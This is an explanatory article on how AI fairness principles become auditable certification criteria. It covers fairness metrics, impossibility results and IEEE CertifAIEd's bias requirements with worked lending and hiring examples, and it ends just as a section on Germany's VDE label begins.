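# Certification schemes for AI ethics and fairness: how principles become auditable criteria

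## What certification is, and why fairness is hard to certify

A certification scheme for AI ethics is a set of rules under which an assessor checks an AI system, or the organisation or people behind it, against written criteria drawn from an ethical principle such as fairness, transparency, accountability or privacy. If the applicant meets the criteria, the certifier issues a certificate or a label. Fairness is hard to certify because the numerical measures researchers have developed for it conflict with one another, although having such measures makes it look like the easiest of these principles to certify.

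Principles came well before any means of checking them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. The checking schemes that followed include a certification programme from IEEE, the international engineers' association; a German label; a fairness score proposed in India; and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The European Union has commissioned standards to accompany its general AI law, the AI Act. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools and Singapore's AI Verify test reports are related schemes, but neither produces a certificate.

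### From a principle to a certificate

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan and has promised to treat people fairly. That promise is too broad to check, so someone has to make it more specific.

The principle first becomes a requirement. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a requirement as a stated need or expectation. An example is that the bank must not put applicants at a disadvantage because of their sex, which is a protected characteristic, meaning an attribute on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A requirement can be very general, but a criterion must be specific enough for an assessor to decide from evidence whether, or how far, the bank meets it. "Over the past year the approval rate for women was at least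 80% of the rate for men" is a criterion. So is "a named manager answers every complaint of discrimination within thirty days", which involves no lending statistics. Both criteria come from the same principle, but a bank could easily meet one and fail the other.

The next step is to collect evidence, such as decision logs, test runs, policy documents and interviews with staff. The assessor compares the evidence with the criterion and judges whether it reaches the pass mark, which is the score or finding needed to meet the criterion. Some judgements need only arithmetic, while others depend on professional opinion, such as whether oversight is "adequate". An audit here means the documented examination of evidence against criteria fixed beforehand. It can lead to a certificate or only to a report.

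The last step is to issue a certificate, a written statement that the applicant has met the requirements. It covers a specific model, version and use. The certifier may repeat its checks periodically to keep the certificate valid, and may suspend or withdraw it if the applicant no longer meets the requirements. ISO/IEC note that a certificate does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

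Conformity assessment is the activity of showing that something meets stated requirements, and three kinds of assessor can carry it out. In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own work, and the resulting statement is called a declaration. A consultant who works for the provider and under its control counts as the provider, so a bank that pays a firm to write a fairness report to the bank's instructions has assessed itself. In a customer assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in what it checks, like a hospital testing software before buying it or a consumer organisation acting for buyers. Only an independent assessment, in which the assessor is free of the provider and has no user's interest, can produce a certification in the strict sense.

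Independence here means freedom from another party's control or authority. A certifier that depends on applicants' fees can still meet this definition. Concerns about fees fall under a separate heading, impartiality, which covers conflicts of interest. Accreditation is meant to address these concerns, among others. An accreditation body examines the certifier and formally recognises that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. This gives outsiders some reason to trust the certifier's judgement, but much less reason to trust the criteria, since a competent and impartial assessor can correctly apply a badly chosen criterion.

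The body that writes a standard does not have to certify anyone against it. ISO does not, and on its introductory page, *Conformity assessment*, it tells applicants to find an external certification body. In other schemes, the owner may also be the certifier, so the same organisation sets the criteria and assesses applicants against them.

Certificates also differ in their object, and four kinds of object matter for AI.

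- A product certificate covers the system itself. For the bank, it would concern what a given version of the lending model does to applicants.
- A management-system certificate covers how the organisation runs things: who is responsible, how it assesses risks, how it reviews and corrects its own work. The model's actual decisions may never come into it.
- A process certificate covers one defined activity, such as the procedure the bank follows to test each model before release.
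- A certificate for a person attests to someone's competence, for instance that of an AI auditor.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, raised the last possibility in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), which suggested certifying both assurance firms and the individual professionals in them. A reader who sees "certified" on a supplier's website will not usually know which of the four is meant. The difference matters because even a well-run organisation can release an unfair model.

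### Putting fairness into formulas

If the object is a product and the principle is fairness, the criterion will often be a comparison between groups. The simplest comparison looks only at who gets the favourable outcome:

selection rate = favourable decisions in the group ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

An impact ratio of 1 means that both groups receive loans at the same rate. Researchers call this condition demographic parity or statistical parity.

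The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from American guidelines on hiring that date from 1978. Under the EEOC (2024) text, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact:

evidence of adverse impact if impact ratio < 0.8

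Under the text, a smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Even when the ratio is low, an employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is valid for the job. The rule is a way to decide where to investigate further, and it has legal critics, particularly when it is applied to hiring software.

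Its official standing in the United States is also in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Commission had sent the White House, for review, a proposal to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the Commission's agenda projected final action on the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The Commission added that its action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

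The impact ratio takes no account of whether the decisions were right. Two other measures do. Call an applicant who would repay the loan a positive case and one who would default a negative case. Then, within each group:

true positive rate = repayers approved ÷ all repayers

false positive rate = defaulters approved ÷ all defaulters

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the name equal opportunity to the condition that the true positive rate is the same in both groups. People who would pay the money back then have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with D for the decision (1 for approval), Y for the outcome (1 for repayment) and G for the group:

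Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal false positive rates are the same condition with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

A system that meets both conditions satisfies what Hardt and his co-authors call equalized odds.

An alternative criterion that simply forbids the model to use the protected characteristic would be quick to verify but would achieve little. As Hardt and colleagues explain, a model can often infer the characteristic from other data about a person, so it can still treat the groups differently without a field marked "sex" or "race".

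### A lending example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and 50 of those in group A would repay it, compared with 20 in group B. A group's base rate is its share of positive cases, which here are the people who would repay, so the base rates are 50% and 20%.

With a perfect predictor, the bank would approve exactly the people who would repay, 50 from A and 20 from B. The true positive rate would be 1 and the false positive rate 0 in both groups. But the selection rates would be 0.5 and 0.2, giving an impact ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold. The bank would therefore have a serious problem as measured by the impact ratio, even though its error rates are identical for the two groups.

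Suppose the bank now equalises selection rates. It still makes 70 loans but approves 35 people from each group, taking the likeliest repayers first. The impact ratio rises to 1. In group A, however, only 35 of the 50 people who would repay get a loan, a true positive rate of 0.7. In group B, all 20 people who would repay get one, and so do 15 who would default. Those 15 loans previously went to people in group A who would have repaid.

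Aiming for 0.8 instead of 1 reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the bank refuses to lend to anyone who would default, it can approve at most 20 people from B, so it can approve only 25 from A and must reject half of the people in A who would repay. If it wants to keep all 50 loans in A, it must approve 40 people from B, and half of those will default.

Equal selection also does not measure how carefully the bank chooses within each group, a weakness that Hardt and colleagues cite from earlier work by Dwork and others. A bank could pick 35 sound borrowers from A and then pick 35 people from B at random. On average, it would select only 7 of the 20 people in B who would repay, but its impact ratio would still be a perfect 1.

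| Lending policy | Approved, A and B | Impact ratio | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 50 and 20 | 0.4 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 35 from each, likely repayers first | 35 and 35 | 1 | 0.7 and 1 | 0 and 0.19 |
| 35 from each, B drawn at random (average result) | 35 and 35 | 1 | 0.7 and 0.35 | 0 and 0.35 |

Equal selection can still be a sensible criterion. If group B's lower repayment rate is the result of past exclusion from credit, someone may reasonably want lending to offset that disadvantage, even if some borrowers default. The perfect predictor selects people only by whether they will repay, whatever the reason. Whether a lender should do the same is a moral and political question that can't be answered from the table.

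### Why the measures cannot all hold

In the example, equal selection conflicts with accurate decisions even when prediction is perfect. Real predictors make mistakes, which create a second conflict, between different ways of being equally accurate across groups. Two results from 2016 and 2017 show when this second conflict arises.

The earlier result concerns risk scores, such as an estimated probability that an applicant will repay. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. Calibration within groups requires scores to match outcomes in each group, so 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 should repay. Balance for the positive class requires repayers in both groups to have the same average score, and balance for the negative class requires the same for defaulters. The paper proves that all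 three conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The reasoning is short enough to give. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With the base rates of the lending example, x = 1 − y in group A and x = 0.25 × (1 − y) in group B. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so prediction must be perfect, with every repayer scoring 1 and every defaulter scoring 0.

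Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately doesn't help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet all three only in situations close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem also holds regardless of how the scores are produced, so a panel of human loan officers would face the same limit.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a companion result for yes-or-no decisions. In place of calibration it uses predictive parity, the condition that a favourable prediction is equally reliable in both groups. For the bank, this means that the same share of approved borrowers repays in A as in B. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for that share, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of repayers whom the bank refuses. Then in any group

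FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates (FPR) must also differ. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as when a bank never approves anyone who would default.

In the loan example, suppose an imperfect model approves 80% of the repayers in each group, and 80% of the people it approves in each group repay. It then approves 40 repayers and 10 defaulters in group A, and 16 repayers and 4 defaulters in group B. The model satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity. But its false positive rate is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 in A and 4 ÷ 80 = 0.05 in B, so someone who will default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

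Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A false positive here harms a defendant by labelling them high-risk when they do not go on to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found both descriptions accurate. In these records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates. More data could not have settled the dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe were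 using different definitions of fairness.

When base rates differ between groups and predictions are fallible, as in most decisions anyone would want to certify, a person who writes a fairness criterion has to choose which meaning of fairness to enforce. The system's purpose can narrow the choice, but not to a single meaning. Chouldechova considers equal selection well suited to employment or admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Outcome data don't settle the choice either. Hardt and colleagues prove that any test that uses only decisions, outcomes and group membership will fail to distinguish some situations that people would intuitively judge differently.

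Assessors can easily end up choosing a fairness measure for convenience. They can compute an impact ratio from just the decisions and the applicants' groups. For a true positive rate, they must also know who would have repaid, and a bank never finds that out about the people it refused. The impact ratio is therefore easier to audit, but it doesn't take into account whether the decisions were correct.

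### Whether criteria can do what principles cannot

Long before most of these schemes existed, Mittelstadt argued that principles alone guarantee very little. AI ethics had borrowed its approach from medical ethics, where a few broad principles do guide practice. He held that those principles work because medicine has supports for them, four of which AI development lacks.

Doctors have the patient's health as a common aim and owe patients a legal duty of loyalty, while private AI developers owe that duty mainly to shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history, including scandals that forced it to write down what good conduct means. It has also tested ways of putting principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and licensing. As a sanction, a doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from IEEE can keep working.

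For certification, the most important part of his argument is about how principles become requirements. Fairness is an "essentially contested concept", which people can sincerely and rationally interpret in incompatible ways. Broad agreement on the word may hide this disagreement until somebody has to write a specific rule. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement involves a new moral decision that needs its own justification, so universal support for "AI should be fair" does not justify requiring an impact ratio of 0.8.

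One reply is that checkable criteria are what is missing. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, point out that many organisations that deploy AI have neither the money nor the skill to test it for bias. They propose a standard test, and a certificate from a neutral authority for systems that pass. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) makes a more modest case for audits inside the company, which count as self-assessment in the vocabulary above. It accepts that AI principles are vague and offer little accountability, but treats them as a usable guide until formal standards exist. Internal auditors would check a system against the company's declared principles before release.

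Mittelstadt would accept much of this. His own remedies include clear requirements, independent ethical auditing, binding accountability structures and licences for the developers of high-risk systems. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of conduct has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it. An outside assessor who can refuse a certificate might provide that enforcement, unless the firm adopts the certificate and carries on as before, which scholars of organisations call decoupling.

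The main disagreement is over whether a criterion can settle what fairness means. Mittelstadt warns against simplifying hard ethical debates to fit a computation, and the mathematics supports this warning. Agarwal and colleagues concede that no single definition of fairness suits every AI system and that rigid thresholds are impractical. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, draw on earlier work by Fazelpour and Danks to make the same complaint about software tools for measuring fairness. Practitioners must still choose among measures, and the tools do not supply the philosophical argument needed to make that choice. A published criterion does have one clear advantage over a principle, which is that it puts the choice in writing, where people who disagree can find it and object.

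Early in 2023, CDEI interviewed experts from fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and medical devices, and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. Many AI standards were still in draft at the time. A scheme that starts before standards are agreed has to write its own criteria, and its certificates are only as good as those criteria.

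To judge the value of a certificate, readers therefore need to know whether the assessor checks the system's effects on people, the organisation's procedures, or only its documents. They also need to know who wrote the criteria, and so chose among the meanings of fairness, and what happens if the applicant fails.

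## IEEE CertifAIEd: ethics criteria drafted by expert focus groups

IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary programme that certifies AI systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Volunteer experts wrote the criteria in small groups. To meet the bias criteria, an applicant mostly has to produce documents that explain its choices, name the people responsible and describe how it watches for bias. The applicant, rather than IEEE, sets the limit on how unequally its system may treat different groups of people, and justifies that limit to the assessor.

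### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

IEEE launched the programme in October 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, or ECPAIS. Its founding members included the consultancy Accenture, Finland's Ministry of Finance and the City of Vienna. Its chair, Meeri Haataja, also led the ethics working group of Finland's AI programme. The members planned to write criteria for transparency, accountability and the reduction of bias, and to create marks that the public would easily recognise.

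To have a say in the criteria, participants had to buy corporate membership of the IEEE Standards Association, IEEE's standards arm. The association's invitation, *The Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS)*, welcomed all individuals and organisations on that condition. Public bodies and civil society groups could join on the same terms, according to *Should we create a certification for AI ethics*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

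Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, publicly disavowed the programme in the month of its launch, although he sat on the law committee of IEEE's AI ethics initiative. He argued that nobody can certify ethics and that a certificate would give cover to companies that wanted to move on from AI's real social effects. He told IAPP that society should set limits on AI through law, and that self-regulation appeals to companies because it makes law look unnecessary. He cited the precedent of privacy seals, where the US Federal Trade Commission had taken action against the certifier TRUSTe for failing to carry out annual re-certifications.

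John Havens, the initiative's executive director, replied that companies would not be certifying themselves, and that lawmakers often refer to standards. He also said that "ethics" in the programme's name meant accountability, not morals or cultural values. A company would have to ask whether it was building what it had said it would build, and whether it had looked for unintended harm. Havens was promising much less than the word "ethics" suggests, and the bias criteria stayed close to his description. The IEEE Standards Association claims more on the programme's current home page, *IEEE CertifAIEd™*, where it calls the programme "the global mark of ethical and trustworthy AI".

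By February 2020 IEEE had finished its criteria for transparency, accountability and bias, and was looking for organisations to try them. It expected to offer a quality mark that autumn. *AI Certification* (2021), an early outside review, described the programme as unfinished. Developers would use recommendations as a checklist, and an organisation other than IEEE would assess their applications. Nobody had decided whether an auditor would verify them. The paper recommended a separate mark for each topic. IEEE later settled on assessment by trained experts, renamed the programme CertifAIEd and added criteria for privacy.

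### Sixteen workshops and a map

The bias criteria came from an expert focus group, a small invited group whose members pool their knowledge in moderated sessions. Ansgar Koene chaired it, and Ali Hessami, who designed the programme's overall process, was its technical editor. According to IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias*, the members were volunteers with backgrounds that included law, computer science, auditing and finance, and other experts joined where the group saw gaps. IEEE does not list anyone who took part on behalf of job applicants, borrowers or other people affected by AI decisions. Yet the same specification tells organisations to consult affected people directly, to avoid making unjustified assumptions about their priorities.

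The group held 16 "ideas capture" workshops and mapped the factors that help or hinder efforts to keep harmful bias out of a system. IEEE calls the factors that help drivers and those that hinder inhibitors. The group included inhibitors because good intentions can fail due to lack of staff, poor management or technical limits. It then turned each factor into a goal, wrote requirements for it, listed the evidence an assessor should ask for and attached a scoring scale.

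Other focus groups used the same method for the other topics. *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (Hessami, 2024) lists five drivers and three inhibitors for accountability, and seven drivers and five inhibitors for privacy. The accountability inhibitors include rubber-stamping and inadequate records. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (2022) has six drivers and three inhibitors, one of which is the protection of trade secrets.

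The bias map has six drivers and only one inhibitor, a lack of transparency about how the organisation makes decisions. It includes training data under this inhibitor, as a choice the organisation has to be open about, rather than as a separate inhibitor. That is odd, given how often unfair models learn from unrepresentative data. IEEE does not explain in the specification how the group settled disagreements or why it stopped at seven factors.

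### What the bias specification requires

IEEE defines algorithmic bias as recommendations or predictions that disproportionately favour one party over another. This bias may be harmful, or it may be a deliberate correction that makes the outcome fairer. IEEE also accepts that nobody can remove bias completely, because every input correlates at least slightly with some protected characteristic. Designers have to balance ethical requirements against one another, for example accuracy against equal false positive rates. No published requirement specifically obliges applicants to explain how they struck that balance, and none prescribes a fairness measure.

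The published table sets out the seven goals, which IEEE numbers G1 to G6 for the drivers and G1b for the inhibitor.

| Goal | What the organisation must do | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G1. Organisational governance | Show the intent and ability to keep bias at an acceptable level, and commit enough resources | Organisation chart, designated posts, assessment of risks in each context of use |
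| G2. Clarity of concept and operation | State the system's purpose, intended users and acceptable performance, and look for systemic biases | Design documents, test results, audit reports |
| G3. Context alignment | Retune and retest the system before moving it to a new setting, and listen to users there | Test results on local data, feedback channels in local languages |
| G4. Justified use of protected characteristics | Identify the characteristics used, explain why, and compare alternatives | A list, a written justification, the expected consequences of leaving them out |
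| G5. Monitoring of system behaviour | Track outcomes for bias and plan when and how to intervene | Intervention triggers, complaints log, benchmark tests |
| G6. Maintaining an acceptable bias profile | Correct bias as it emerges, using trained staff | Proof of staff competence, performance records before and after a correction |
| G1b. Lack of process transparency | Refrain from hiding key decisions, or from citing intellectual property to block investigations into bias | Accessible records, a procedure for handling access requests |

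The middle column summarises what IEEE calls ethical foundational requirements. These can be normative (mandatory) or instructive (recommended). Every requirement in the published table is normative.

IEEE also specifies which of five kinds of duty holder are responsible for each duty. For a hiring tool, the developer might be the firm that trains a model to rank applicants, and the integrator might be the firm that builds the model into recruitment software. The operator would be the employer or agency that runs the software, and the maintainer would be whoever monitors and updates it. The regulator enforces the law. One company can hold several of these roles.

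Except for G1, every row assigns its duties to the developer, integrator, operator and maintainer together. If the tool's developer and the employer are different companies, the table does not specify which duties belong to which company. IEEE notes that the integrator is usually accountable for the whole system. Under G5 and G6, IEEE also asks for contract clauses specifying who is accountable if monitoring or correction fails.

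An initial risk exercise rates the harm a system could do as low, medium or high impact. High-impact systems have to meet all the requirements, medium-impact systems fewer, and low-impact systems the fewest. Every row in the published table carries only the high-impact label, so an outsider can't tell which requirements a low-impact applicant may skip.

The assessor then scores the evidence. For most goals the scale is:

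- 5: excels baseline requirements
- 4: sustains baseline requirements
- 3: meets baseline requirements (the usual pass mark)
- 2: needs improvement
- 1: does not meet requirements

Elements that carry a particularly strong risk may need a score above 3. G3 has its own scale, on which 0 is nonconformance, 1 is partial conformance and 2 is conformance. IEEE does not state whether a 1 is enough to pass. The assessor also records whether there are any critical findings against the mandatory requirements.

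### A hiring tool under goal G4

G4 is the clearest example of how the scheme turns a principle into a score. The principle is that an employer should not treat applicants worse because of their sex. IEEE still allows an organisation to use protected characteristics, such as sex, if it can justify doing so. For example, some medical procedures properly differ between men and women, and a developer may need data on sex to counteract discrimination that arises through factors correlated with sex. Forbidding a hiring tool to use such data would also achieve little, since the tool can often infer an applicant's sex from other data.

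Suppose a developer finds that its ranking model lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment, which hurts women who have taken parental leave. The developer decides to use data on applicants' sex to measure the effect and correct for it. Under G4, it must identify the protected characteristics the tool uses, explain their purpose and why it is appropriate in this context, and show that it explored alternatives.

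The evidence is a set of documents. In one, the developer lists sex as the only protected characteristic in use. In another, the developer describes the correction and argues that it is appropriate and proportionate. The developer might report that it first tried deleting employment gaps from the data, but the disparity barely changed because other fields carried the same information. The developer must also explain what it expects to happen without the correction, and could report a test in which 30% of men and 18% of women reached an interview, an impact ratio of 0.6. IEEE wants these documents to be accessible to appropriate parties, such as regulators and affected citizens. Evidence on whether employment law permits the correction belongs with the evidence of legal compliance under G1.

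The assessor reads the documents and gives a score. IEEE publishes no examples of what earns each score on G4, so the following examples are partly guesswork. A bare statement that the tool uses sex "to improve fairness" would presumably earn a 1 or a 2. A full list, a convincing justification and a real comparison of alternatives should earn a 3, which passes. An assessor gets little guidance from the words "sustains" and "excels" on when to give a higher score.

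Suppose that with the correction in place, 30% of men and 21% of women reach an interview. The impact ratio is 0.7, still below the four-fifths threshold. The developer can still pass G4, because that goal concerns its reasons for using data on sex, which may be good. The disparity matters under G5, where the developer has to specify what level of bias will trigger an intervention. It has to act if it chooses an impact ratio of 0.8, but not if it chooses 0.65. The assessor can reject a poor justification for the lower figure, but has no published limit to compare it with.

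A rival tool that penalises employment gaps but uses no data on sex could satisfy G4 even more easily. Its developer would not have to justify using a protected characteristic and so would need almost no paperwork, even if the tool's impact ratio stayed at 0.6. The assessor would have to catch the problem through the search for systemic biases under G2 or the monitoring under G5.

### How much the criteria leave open

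The published table lists 28 items of evidence. At most seven of them concern what the system does when someone tests or runs it, such as results on local data, benchmark tests and performance records before and after a correction. The others are mainly charts, justifications, procedures, contract clauses and proof of staff competence. These documents are useful because a company with nobody in charge of bias and no log of complaints will probably discover problems late. However, an assessor could not use them to find out how many women the hiring tool selects.

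IEEE does not explain why the specification sets no numerical limit, but it stresses that bias depends heavily on context and on who is affected. It gives this as a reason to consult those people and consider the wider setting in which a system operates. It avoids specifics where possible to leave applicants some flexibility, and expects users to adapt the generic criteria to particular sectors and cultures, a step it calls profiling. Hessami gives e-health, mobility and financial services as examples.

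No single fairness measure suits every system, which is some reason to leave out a numerical limit that would apply to all of them. A profile for hiring tools could still set a limit for hiring. The generic criteria leave that choice to the applicant, which has an obvious interest in a limit that its system already meets.

Outsiders can also see only the top level of the bias suite's three levels of detail, which are separate from the three levels of impact. The overall score, from 1 to 5, aggregates how well the applicant meets goals at the lower levels, so someone with the published specification and all of an applicant's documents still could not reproduce it.

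The specification carries a notice that it is not an IEEE standard or a consensus document. IEEE also disclaims any warranty of its accuracy, effectiveness or completeness. Such disclaimers are routine in technical publishing, but the lack of consensus status matters in practice. A draft IEEE standard must go through an official approval process, whereas the bias criteria were reviewed by members of the same activity that produced them. IEEE warns that without updates the certification may no longer reflect current technology, law and best practice.

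### How a product gets its certificate

The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* divides the certification process into four phases. In the enquiry phase, the parties agree on the system's ethical scope, complexity and impact. Ethics profiling then establishes the risks and selects the relevant criteria. In the assessment phase, the applicant supplies evidence, which IEEE's authorised experts evaluate against those criteria. The final phase is certification and the award of a mark.

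The main document is the "Case for Ethics", in which the applicant argues that its product meets the criteria. According to IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, an authorised certifier reviews this document independently and writes a report, which may suggest improvements. The certifier then issues the certificate and adds the product to a registry. The separate review is important because IEEE describes the assessment as a collaboration between its experts and the applicant's developers. Collaboration can help a company that is new to the process, but it also makes it uncomfortable for the experts to fail that company.

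IEEE calls this product certification, but it is a hybrid of product and management-system certification, because much of what an assessor checks under the bias criteria is about the organisation. G1 concerns governance, and G5 and G6 depend largely on plans, staff and assigned responsibilities.

### The Vienna email sorter

The programme's first real-world test took place at Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's city-owned utility and transport company. Its energy subsidiary receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Staff used to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories, which took up one person's entire working day. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand past emails to do the sorting. An employee still reads every email and decides how to respond, so an error would most likely send a message to the wrong team.

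Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, described the assessment in the IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*. The company first explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts. The panel considered 26 ethical values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, and rated how likely the system was to undermine each. It concluded that the system was low-risk and that accountability was the most relevant of the four criteria sets. IEEE then sent the company 43 of its accountability criteria. Some were technical, such as error analysis, and others were organisational, such as avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference".

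The company responded with a 150-page Case for Ethics. Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, say it included system architecture, data analysis results, strategy papers, organisation charts, screenshots and meeting minutes. They describe this in their slides as a fair amount of work. The panel commented on every criterion, suggested improvements and confirmed that the system merited certification.

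The panel did not apply the bias criteria. It had considered discrimination in its initial screening, which may well have been enough for a low-risk email sorter. A full bias assessment could have checked, for instance, whether the system misroutes emails more often when the writer's German is weak. The case shows how much depends on the screening, where a few experts decide whether anyone will examine fairness in detail.

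The assessment covered one email sorter and one of the four criteria sets, but IEEE Standards Association's announcement, *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021), gave a broader impression by presenting Vienna as the first city in the world to earn the mark. *AI Certification* had recommended separate marks for separate topics, which would have made it clear at least that only one criteria set had been used. A reader considering using the framework commented under Schabus's article to ask what the 26 values and 43 criteria were.

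Schabus judged the framework practical for applicants and strict enough to protect the people affected. He was not a detached observer, because the City of Vienna was a founding member of ECPAIS and he had praised the programme's early results in IEEE's announcement of February 2020. It is sensible to try out a new procedure on a friendly applicant with a low-risk system, but doing so does little to show whether the assessors would refuse anyone.

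### Certificates for people and a lighter mark for products

The IEEE Standards Association also certifies individuals through the *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Professional Certification*, which is open to people with at least a year's experience of using AI at work. Candidates take a course and pass an exam to earn a certificate that lasts three years. The certificate and exam cost $499 for IEEE members and $649 for others, and a self-study course costs another $699 or $799. Employing a certified professional does not certify a company's products.

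IEEE mostly publishes figures about people. In November 2024, when it announced a joint specification that drew on a German scheme, IEEE Standards Association counted 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries. Its *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* listed about 300 in July 2026. IEEE's public register listed about 240 certified professionals in November 2026. Many names appear on both lists, so the two figures can't be added together. IEEE Standards Association's product certification page links to a registry of certified products but gives no total. The number of authorised assessors has clearly grown, but this is little evidence of how many systems have earned a certificate.

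IEEE now also offers a cheaper mark for products, described in IEEE Standards Association's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*. A lead assessor pays $999 a year for a licence to carry out basic reviews and use the logo "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". The company behind the product pays $499 a year for a registry listing and can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999, less the listing fee. IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification, and the steps it lists include no independent review by a certifier. Buyers will need to know that the "Assessed" logo does not mean a product is certified.

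### IEEE 7003 and the bias profile

IEEE has a formal standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, which is separate from the certification criteria. Koene and Paula Boddington of the University of Oxford proposed it, as Koene wrote on the website Technology and Society. The work took seven years, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, a research institute at the University of Nottingham. IEEE published the standard in January 2025.

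The standard and the certification criteria share people and ideas. Gerlinde Weger, a member of Koene's focus group, chaired the working group for the standard. In the IEEE Standards Association's *The Bias Against Bias*, she discusses facial recognition systems that fail to recognise some kinds of people. She thinks the bias was probably unintentional and that a more diverse team would probably have found it before launch. Her working group distinguishes such harmful bias from productive bias, which developers introduce on purpose to improve a system's results.

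The standard centres on a "bias profile", which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes as a repository in which an organisation documents everything it considers and decides about bias over the system's life. For the hiring tool, the profile would record the decision to use data on sex, the reasons for it and any later change. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2024) also covers how to choose data for validating a system and how to set and communicate the limits of its use. If the developer had validated the hiring tool only on graduate applicants, the developer should warn employers against using it to fill senior posts. The standard includes advice on preventing users from misreading results, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause.

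In IEEE 7003, "bias profile" means the written record. The certification criteria also use the phrase, in G6, but there it appears to mean the pattern of bias the system shows, which the organisation must keep within acceptable bounds.

The two documents also serve different users. IEEE (2025) intends the standard to help creators of AI systems define, measure and communicate how a system uses bias. They can download the full text for free and follow it from the start of a project without applying to anyone. The certification criteria are for assessors, and specify what evidence to request and what score is enough to pass. A well-kept bias profile would supply much of the evidence for G2, G4 and G5, but the published certification criteria do not require applicants to follow IEEE 7003.

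## The German label that breaks values into observable facts

In 2020 a German group proposed a label that would grade AI systems on justice and other values, much as the European Union's energy label grades refrigerators. The method breaks each value into questions with ranked answers, so that an assessor can give a grade by checking facts. VDE, Germany's association of electrical engineers, later wrote the method into a free specification, VDE SPEC 90012, which lists what earns each grade from A to G. Most of the facts an assessor checks concern what the developer has done and written down. Under the rules for combining grades, a system can get a C for fairness even if its developer ignored bias.

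VDE led the group together with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation. The foundation says it published nine principles for algorithms in 2019 and then had to work out how to get anyone to apply them. Most of the other members came from universities and research institutes, in fields from philosophy to computer science. HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart that took part, reports that the group considered ethics boards inside companies but feared they would quickly become a formality. The group wanted something measurable that others could enforce.

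### From a value to an observable

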